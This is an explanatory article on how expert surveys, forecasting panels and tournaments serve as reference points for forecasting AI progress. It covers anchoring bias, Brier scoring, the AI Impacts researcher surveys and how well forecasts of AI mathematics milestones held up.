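# Official and Expert Assessments as Reference Points for Forecasting AI Progress

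## What an outside reference point does in a forecast of AI progress

In a survey that closed in December 2024, AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In September 2026, an OpenAI system solved one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids.

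Forecasting AI progress means attaching dates or probabilities to what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and how they will affect the economy. Forecasters usually start with someone else's number and adjust it using what they know. That number, called a reference point or anchor, may come from a survey of researchers, a forecasting panel, a government-backed report, an official energy projection, an evaluator's test results or a company leader's prediction. The choice of reference point matters because most people do not move far from where they start. For example, a forecaster who started from 2054 in January 2025 and subtracted ten years would still have missed by 18 years.

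The simplest reason to use an outside reference point is that it draws on what other people know. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* pools the expectations of more specialists than any forecaster could consult alone. The project's leader, Katja Grace, defends such surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the ground that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides to speed up or regulate a technology is already relying on some view of the future, she argues, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. Grace does not claim more than that, and advises readers to treat the figures as rough estimates.

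An outside source can also supply a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that leading benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems) often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems come close to full marks. A forecaster can use this as a first estimate of how soon a new benchmark will saturate, before looking at its questions.

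An outside reference point can also check enthusiasm within a group. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among the staff, 91% expected it, compared with 39% of the public. Anthropic staff hear near-unanimity at work every day, and the public figure is a useful reminder that people outside the company are less convinced, though it does not settle who is right. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 the kind of mathematical progress that came in 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recalls. Moving towards either Marcus's view or the researchers' median would have made Schmidt's forecast less accurate.

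### The anchoring effect

In psychology, an anchor is a number that pulls people's estimates toward it, even when it carries no information about the answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) reports an experiment in which participants watched a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 being spun. They first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, so a 55-point difference on the wheel shifted the median by 20 points. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

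A second experiment in the same paper is closer to what happens in AI forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and gave a median answer of 512; the other saw the same numbers in descending order and gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students' starting points, the first few steps of the multiplication, were relevant this time, but the students stopped adjusting much too soon, which leads to large errors when a quantity grows by multiplication.

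Many quantities in AI grow that way. Todd attributes a run of forecasts from early 2025 that proved too slow to doubt about which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, but nobody could be sure it would stay fast, so the forecasts often landed halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. Progress then followed the newer trend. Unlike anchoring on a number from the wheel of fortune, splitting the difference was a defensible response to real doubt, but the two look the same from the outside because both leave an estimate too close to its starting point.

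A forecaster who uses an anchor deliberately, unlike one subject to the anchoring effect, can give a reason for the starting value and for each step away from it. An easy precaution is to write down a private estimate before looking at anyone else's. The forecaster can then see the gap between the two numbers and has to explain it instead of quietly closing it.

### Measurement, synthesis and prediction

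Assessments of AI mix three kinds of statement, often on the same page. A measurement describes the present. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, a figure that Sarma and colleagues cite: the model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person that long. A synthesis gathers what other people have already found. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe their *International AI Safety Report 2026* as "a synthesis of the existing research" on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. A prediction commits its author to something that has not happened yet. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, collected such commitments from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy, whose median member gave a 60% chance that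 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. (These are seven problems, Navier–Stokes among them, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000.)

An accurate measurement can still make a poor forecast. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the best AI score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. A forecaster who entered 40% for the coming year because it was a known fact would in effect have predicted that progress would stop.

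A synthesis can only appear after the studies it gathers. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and its writers issued two updates that autumn because, as Sarma and colleagues note, capabilities were advancing too fast for an annual schedule. Syntheses can also make one piece of evidence look like several. The RAND review is a synthesis of public literature and endorses no forecast of its own. The 2047 median it reports for machines that beat humans at every task comes from an October 2023 survey, so a reader who treats the review and the survey as two sources that agree is counting the same evidence twice. Predictions can at least be checked eventually against what happens.

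### Capability, deployment and economic effect

A forecaster also needs to specify what is being predicted, and much apparent disagreement about AI comes from people predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people build that ability into widely used products; and when productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. We can call these capability, deployment and economic effect.

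The economic effects of a technology can come long after the technology works. In American manufacturing, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Similarly, according to the RAND review, a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 "may both be correct". The delay could be shorter for AI, because software spreads without new wiring, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own adoption.

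The record so far fits the distinction, since the same people greatly underestimated progress in mathematics but were about right about the economy. Todd, who was more bullish than most members of the expert panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, about a third of what AI had reached by September. On deployment, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to be wary of judging a source's forecasts on one target by its record on another.

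Sacher and colleagues found a similar pattern in people's beliefs. Anthropic's employees and US workers disagree far more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs. More than half of Anthropic's employees think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. Yet in both groups, people who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong.

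Deployment probably doesn't explain every gap between forecast dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. Most of those 69 years probably come from the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to deployment, but this is doubtful because "automatable" concerns what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

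### Medians, intervals and scores

Sources usually report a median. In one person's forecast of a date, the median is the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. In a group's forecasts, it is the middle answer. A median of 2054 is compatible with a fair chance that the event happens before 2030, so it doesn't justify concluding that the event won't happen during one's career.

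A range of dates shows uncertainty that a single year leaves out. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100, under a definition that covers most non-physical work at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI does arrive by then, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not is some way after the headline figure of 2050.

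Once a question resolves, meaning it gets a definite answer, the forecast can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

For example, the expert panel's median answer to the question about Millennium problems was 60%, but Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The event happened, so the outcome is 1.

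| Forecast | Gap from the outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.490 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| 81% | 0.19 | 0.036 |
| Average | 0.43 | 0.229 |

The average of the squared gaps, 0.229, is the Brier score of the three forecasts together, and it combines bias and noise. All three forecasts were too low, by 0.43 on average. This average error in one direction is the bias, and its square is 0.185. The remaining 0.044 is noise, the scatter of the forecasts around their own average of 57%. Someone who had averaged the three forecasts would have scored 0.185, better than the typical forecaster among them, because averaging removes noise, but it does not reduce the bias they share, however many forecasts are included.

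A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about seven in ten of the events they give 70% occur. Checking this takes dozens of forecasts, so one resolved question isn't enough. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose half the events in a list occur. A person who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and their Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better). Another person who gives each event either 90% or 10%, and leans the right way nine times in ten, is equally well calibrated and scores 0.09.

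Scoring long-range forecasts early can bias the results toward fast progress. A "by 2040" question can resolve in 2026 only if the answer is yes, so a scorecard drawn up now includes developments that came sooner than expected but omits those that will miss their deadlines. Questions whose deadlines have passed are fairer evidence.

### Five tests for a source

Before using a source's number, a forecaster can ask whether the source makes a claim that can be checked. "AI will solve a Millennium problem by 2040" is easy to check. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of another of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of code that a computer could check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's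 most famous problem* (2026). A claim about AGI is harder to check, and the answer to the expert panel's question about it depends on whether most of the panellists will agree that AGI exists.

The next thing to find out is how old the information is, counting from when people gave their answers rather than from the publication date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still citing a survey answered in October 2023 as the most recent large survey of experts.

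Often nobody has scored a source's past forecasts for accuracy, and the RAND review lists the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. An unscored source can still be worth using, but forecasters then have to rely on its reasoning instead of a track record.

A fourth test is whether the source draws on evidence that others lack. OpenAI produced its Navier–Stokes proof with an internal system (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026), so some people at the company could have based a forecast on evidence that no outsider had. Even a careful review of published papers can't provide such evidence.

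The last test is what the author gains or loses by the answer. Employees of AI companies do badly on this test, though they do well on the fourth, because high expectations of AI raise the value of the firms they work for. A researcher who fills in a survey for a flat $50 has no such reason to bias the answer, but also has little reason to think hard about it.

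## Surveys of AI researchers

The year 2047, cited in many discussions of when AI will match humans, comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts has run the survey four times and reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Nearly all the questions have stayed the same, so forecasters can see how researchers' answers to the same question changed over eight years, which few other sources allow.

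### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts invites everyone who recently published at certain venues and whose address it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50 and sent several reminders, and 15% took part. Half of the respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less.

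Each respondent sees a randomly chosen part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 774 answered a similar one about the full automation of labour, and about 250 gave forecasts for each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song.

AI Impacts asks about dates in two forms and randomly assigns each respondent one of them. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents estimate in how many years the event will have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years form, they estimate how likely the event is within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both forms give three points on a curve of probability against time.

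The analysts then fill in the rest of the curve. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which here means a smooth curve that starts at zero today, climbs towards 100% and has two adjustable parameters. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's fitted chance that the event happens within t years, the pooled forecast of n people is the plain average:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. People often call it the median forecast, but it is not the median of the years respondents named, and it may not match any of them.

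The form of the question has a large effect on forecasts. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2023 respondents who named years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, the median person in the first group put even odds 20 years away, while the median person in the second gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years. AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from the wording. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts. AI Impacts weights them equally, so the published date of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

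### The headline dates

The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. For full automation of labour, the date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026 under a title that describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought", so the forecast dates seem to have kept getting earlier.

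Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' even-odds date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. On the 32 individual tasks that appeared in both surveys, the even-odds date moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the surveys had convinced researchers that AI was much further along, one would expect their dates for individual tasks to have moved much earlier too. Grace and her co-authors found no notable effect from inviting researchers from more venues, so a different mix of respondents is probably not the reason for the 13-year shift. Researchers' general outlook seems to have changed much more than their expectations for particular tasks.

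### Two questions, 69 years apart

The survey defines HLMI as the point when machines can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labour is the point when the same is true of every occupation. Both questions include the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". An occupation is presumably a bundle of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. In the 2023 survey, however, researchers put it 69 years later, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

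Grace and her co-authors say they do not know why the two forecasts differ, but suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question asks people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the difference only if researchers thought such a disruption likely. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science is undisrupted, but gave full automation only about a 20% chance by 2051 with no such condition. For both figures to hold, the chance of undisrupted science could be no more than about 40%, since 40% of 50% is 20%. It is hard to believe that a typical AI researcher thinks a civilisation-wide breakdown of science by mid-century is more likely than not.

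Another possible explanation is the questions that came first. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to go. The most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, ahead of science and healthcare. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation", or have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

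The run-up seems the most likely of these explanations to account for much of the difference, though no experiment has separated them. The size of the difference matters more to a forecaster than its cause. The change in wording should have had no effect, or a small one in the opposite direction, but it moved the answer by nearly as many years as AI research has existed.

### How far the analyst moves the result

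In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), published by AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski rebuilt the analysis of the 2023 data from scratch and varied the analysts' choices one at a time to see which mattered.

The pooled result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the fitted gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though, and the bad ones had little effect on the average.

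The choice between pooling forecasts by mean or by median matters more. Suppose five researchers give an event chances of 0%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% by 2040. The mean is 31% and the median is 5%. If the same five give chances of 5%, 60%, 95%, 99% and 100% by 2100, the mean is 72% and the median is 95%. The median follows the majority, so it stays low for longer and then rises steeply, while a minority with extreme views can raise the mean for early dates and lower it for later ones. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real data on full automation by 2080 or 2100, with one large cluster of researchers near 0%, another near 100%, and an average that describes neither.

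Averaging the years instead of the probabilities does not work, because a few people entered enormous numbers. When asked how many years it would take for full automation to reach a 50% chance, respondents gave a mean answer of about 784,000 and a median of 70. Some statisticians favour taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. Under that rule, forecasts of 0.1% and 10% combine to 1%, while the ordinary mean gives 5%. But the method fails on these data because too many of the fitted curves are at practically 0% or 100%.

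Adamczewski's largest change was to treat tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and to pool the answers with equal weight.

| Question and pooling rule | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (full automation), mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The rerun put even odds of full automation at 2110, a little before the published 2116.)

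The same survey answers can therefore support 2047, 2073 or a date in the twenty-second century. Most of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from combining the questions, because Adamczewski's method gives nearly the same 50% year as the original method on each question alone. Switching from the mean to the median mainly narrows the range, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the switch is an improvement.

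The case for combining the questions is stronger, because readers given two dates tend to pick one. Adamczewski found that seven of 20 works citing the survey reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone who reads "the expert forecast" in an article has seen the earlier date, the one for tasks, and has probably not heard of the other.

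### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but the surveys also contain many nearer-term forecasts. In early 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities checked 32 of these that were made in 2016.

In the survey, a task is feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot see what a lab could do, so Levermore (2023) looked for public demonstrations, assuming that anything feasible five and a half years after the survey would have appeared in public a year later, by February 2023. This test is strict because a lab may be able to do something it never shows. By Levermore's count, AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech as well as a human and winning at poker. The 22 it had not reached included folding laundry and beating the best players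 at the computer game StarCraft. Levermore calls these judgements somewhat subjective and would not have been surprised by any total from 7 to 15.

The experts' probabilities implied about nine successes, so they had the overall pace nearly right. Their Brier score was 0.21. Levermore found that less optimistic forecasts, with every date 1.5 times further away, would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and more optimistic ones, with every date 1.5 times closer, would have worsened it to 0.29.

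The experts expected nine successes in 32, or 28%. Someone who knew only that overall rate and gave every milestone a 28% chance would have scored 0.216, practically the same as the experts' 0.21, so on this measure the experts' opinions about *which* tasks would come first added almost nothing. Their score is better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but that is a weak baseline when fewer than a third of the events happened.

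That score slightly understates the experts' accuracy because Levermore took a shortcut. The survey gives only the years in which each milestone reaches a 10%, 50% and 90% probability, and where the cut-off fell between two of these years, Levermore used the lower probability. Six of the ten milestones that were met were therefore scored as 10% forecasts, and those six account for about 70% of the total penalty. Levermore estimates that the shortcuts in the analysis made the score 5–10% worse, which would put the true figure nearer 0.20. The experts also had some success in predicting which milestones would come sooner, since shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random worsens the score to about 0.27 on average. (Levermore tried a single shuffle and got 0.31.) AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

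The exercise covers one survey and 32 related events, and it ended two weeks before GPT-4 came out. A repeat would now be much more informative. In the median forecasts from 2016, 28 of the 32 milestones had at least even odds of being reached within ten years, by the summer of 2026. The four exceptions were writing a New York Times bestseller, translating a newly discovered language, winning the Putnam competition (a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates) and proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Researchers expected the theorems last, with even odds in 2066.

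### The mathematics forecasts

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, the two that researchers expected to take AI longest were still mathematical. They gave AI even odds of proving theorems publishable in top journals within 22 years (about 2045) and of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years (about 2050). They expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house ten years before AI could solve such a problem.

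OpenAI published its system's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In November, Williams reports, independent mathematicians confirmed the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. By October, Todd notes, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. The 2023 survey's forecast for a Millennium-type problem was therefore about 24 years too late, and its forecast for publishable theorems was at least 19 years too late.

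A forecast can be 24 years out and still be reasonable, because half of all events should happen before a good forecaster's median date, and some of them long before. The forecasts should be judged by how much probability the researchers gave to the early years. If someone with a median 27 years away thought the breakthrough equally likely in each year until it came, they gave it roughly a 2.5% chance each year, or 7% within three years. The theorem forecast needs no such assumption, because the median answer in 2016 was a 10% chance within ten years, or by 2026. (The task included coming up with the theorems as well as proving them, so it is debatable whether AI has fully done it.) A calibrated forecaster should see surprises like these about once in every ten to fourteen forecasts. The two forecasts are not independent, though, since whatever made AI good at one task made it good at the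 other.

The forecast in the 2024 survey is harder to excuse. Researchers answered more than a year after the previous survey, when AI had become visibly better at mathematics, and their date for AI solving a Millennium-type problem was about 2054. Unless AI Impacts calculated the two figures differently, that was four years later than the previous survey's date, and they gave it less than two years before the event.

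Other forecasters also had trouble with this question. Todd, who follows AI closely and expected fast progress, gave a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, partly because he believed that solving hard problems with known answers was very different from having new ideas. The median member of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* came much closer, giving a 60% chance by 2040, but the panel's question also counted AI substantially helping human mathematicians.

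Levermore's result and this one are compatible. Through early 2023, AI researchers were good at judging the average speed of progress across a broad list of tasks, but much worse at predicting which hard task AI would be able to do early. A forecaster who looks up the date for one particular capability is relying on the second kind of judgment.

### Is human-level AI always 15 to 25 years away?

People often dismiss all such dates because experts have supposedly been saying "in about twenty years" since the 1950s. The claim goes back to Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who reviewed a collection of published predictions in 2012 and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. If experts always say this, whatever the year, their answers depend on something other than the state of AI. They may choose twenty years because it is near enough to be exciting and too far off for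 anyone to hold them to it.

If the claim held for surveys, the predicted date would slip by a year every year. There are now enough surveys to check this. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the earliest survey covered here, whose first results came out in 2014. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a survey run in 2019, between AI Impacts' first two rounds.

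| Survey | Even odds of human-level AI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom (first results 2014) | 2040–2050 | 26–36 |
| AI Impacts 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

Only the last row falls between 15 and 25. From 2016 to 2022 the forecast date barely changed, as one would expect if respondents had a date in mind and saw no reason to change it. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* pointed out at the time that the number of years remaining was shrinking. The comparison is imperfect because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns, Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the questions, including the definition of human-level AI. Still, the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds used nearly identical wording and are enough to refute the claim in its strong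 form.

However, when Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, those respondents' date had moved from 2062 to 2076. That is a shift of 14 years in three, far more than the claim predicts. The group as a whole therefore looked stable even though the members who were surveyed twice had changed their minds considerably.

Armstrong and Sotala may still have been right about the predictions they studied. People who publish a date for human-level AI have usually volunteered it, and someone who expects it in 2100 has little reason to write an article saying so. AI Impacts asks everyone on its list for a prediction, including people who would never have volunteered one.

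### Who answers, and who does not

In 2023, 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not take part in its survey. Grace (2024) summarized the results online in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. One reader objected that researchers who were not worried about AI probably ignored the invitation and would have answered differently, in which case the results describe the worried minority.

Grace replied in the October 2025 methodology FAQ that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Previous research suggests a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited, and a comparable recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation did not mention risk, so people could not easily have declined because of that topic. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Respondents who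 said they had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%.

These are good answers to the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures, but they are less relevant to the dates. The most relevant evidence on dates concerns researchers who took their first degree in Asia. They were 16% less likely than average to respond and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a perfectly representative sample would have given an earlier date, but the effect is small. Even if half of those invited had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would move the average by less than a year, whereas the form of the question moves it by 17 years. AI Impacts concedes that some non-response bias must remain, and suggests paying a few people much more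 than $50 to see whether people reluctant to respond think differently.

The mathematics result also bears on this objection. If enthusiasts, or people alarmed by fast progress, were over-represented, then the full population of researchers would have given even later dates for a Millennium-type problem and been even more wrong. Such selection may exist, but it cannot explain why the survey forecasts were too late.

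A more serious weakness, which Grace names in the same FAQ, is that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". Researchers disagree so much that most of their predictions must be far off. The average could still be accurate, since errors in opposite directions cancel out, but this did not happen with the predictions about mathematics.

### What the surveys can anchor

The most dependable finding in these surveys is that researchers' opinions vary widely. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of researchers put the chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. For 2103, the range is 25% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from question wording rather than real disagreement, but no pooling rule removes it. Forecasters can check their own estimates against the range. Anyone who gives 0.1% or 95% for 2048 is outside the middle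 half of a very large group of specialists, and should be able to explain what the others have missed. Anyone who claims that "the experts agree" on a date, early or late, is mistaken. Researchers may not realise how far apart they are, as 44% thought their own view of when HLMI would arrive differed "not much" from that of the typical AI researcher.

Forecasters can also use the surveys to judge the direction of change, but this takes more care. A comparison between years works only if the question and its form stay the same, and it is safer with many items than with one. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for HLMI, full automation and 21 of 32 tasks all moved earlier, and progress since then has borne that out. But the forecast for Millennium-type problems moved in the wrong direction between 2023 and 2024. The size of a shift is less reliable than its direction, because in a single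 year the same population moved its dates by one year, 13 years or 48 years depending on what AI Impacts asked.

The surveys cannot supply a date, but forecasters who must quote one can follow Adamczewski's advice and give two points instead of a single year, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Such figures can also be old when published. AI Impacts had collected the 2024 forecasts by December of that year and published them 21 months later.

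## Forecasting panels, tournaments and AI forecasters

Forecasting tournaments and panels try to give people a reason to be accurate, whereas AI Impacts pays its respondents the same whether their dates turn out right or wrong. The organisers write questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, score the forecasts when the answer is known, and often offer prize money for accuracy. Some also survey the same people every month, which shows who changes their mind and who is consistently right.

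The method has a good record outside AI. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament. Sarma and colleagues note that the tournament showed that scoring forecasts can identify people and methods that do much better than simple baselines. Most people now called superforecasters come from that tournament. Under the definition in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they were among the most accurate 2% of forecasters in one of its years, and the others earned the label on Good Judgment Open, a public website. Both groups earned it mostly on geopolitical questions.

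Forecasters can also learn from repeated scoring. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked AI experts' and superforecasters' predictions of benchmark scores. At first, both groups greatly underestimated progress. According to Sarma and colleagues, the AI experts were better calibrated by the second year, while the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

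The main drawback is the work needed to define the questions. Forecasting works best with clear definitions, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argues that these take a lot of work to write for a subject as vague as AI progress. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, tried asking several overlapping questions about one vague idea and combining the answers into an index, but this takes even more work, and forecasters can find near-identical questions dull. In practice, organisers ask many questions about things that somebody already measures, such as benchmark scores, revenue and prices.

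### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on threats to humanity that has become one of the most useful tests of AI forecasts. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, who worked through four stages of discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

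By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had put on the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concerned the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

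| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. Scored as a yes-or-no question, the olympiad forecasts would have earned the superforecasters a Brier score of about 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. On each of the four questions, the experts gave what actually happened between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios makes the results 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts. But that treats the outcomes as independent, and the same few language models probably account for most of them. A ratio of about three, roughly what a single question gives, is safer.

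Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate, where it was slow. The experts' better result on AI may be due as much to this general optimism as to any special insight into AI.

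Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend. These comparisons cover all 38 questions. On the AI benchmarks alone, the no-change rule must have done badly, because scores rose so much. Extending the trend is harder to beat, so a forecaster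 who consults a panel about a quantity with a clear trend should also extrapolate that trend.

FRI had also hoped to learn whose views about distant risks to trust, but correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero. The people who were right about 2024 did not share a view about human extinction by 2100, so their accuracy didn't support any particular view. The next group of questions resolves in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

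### Errors that cancel out

An older tournament had already shown that forecasters can underestimate the pace of progress on one measure of AI and overestimate it on another. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts for those questions in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

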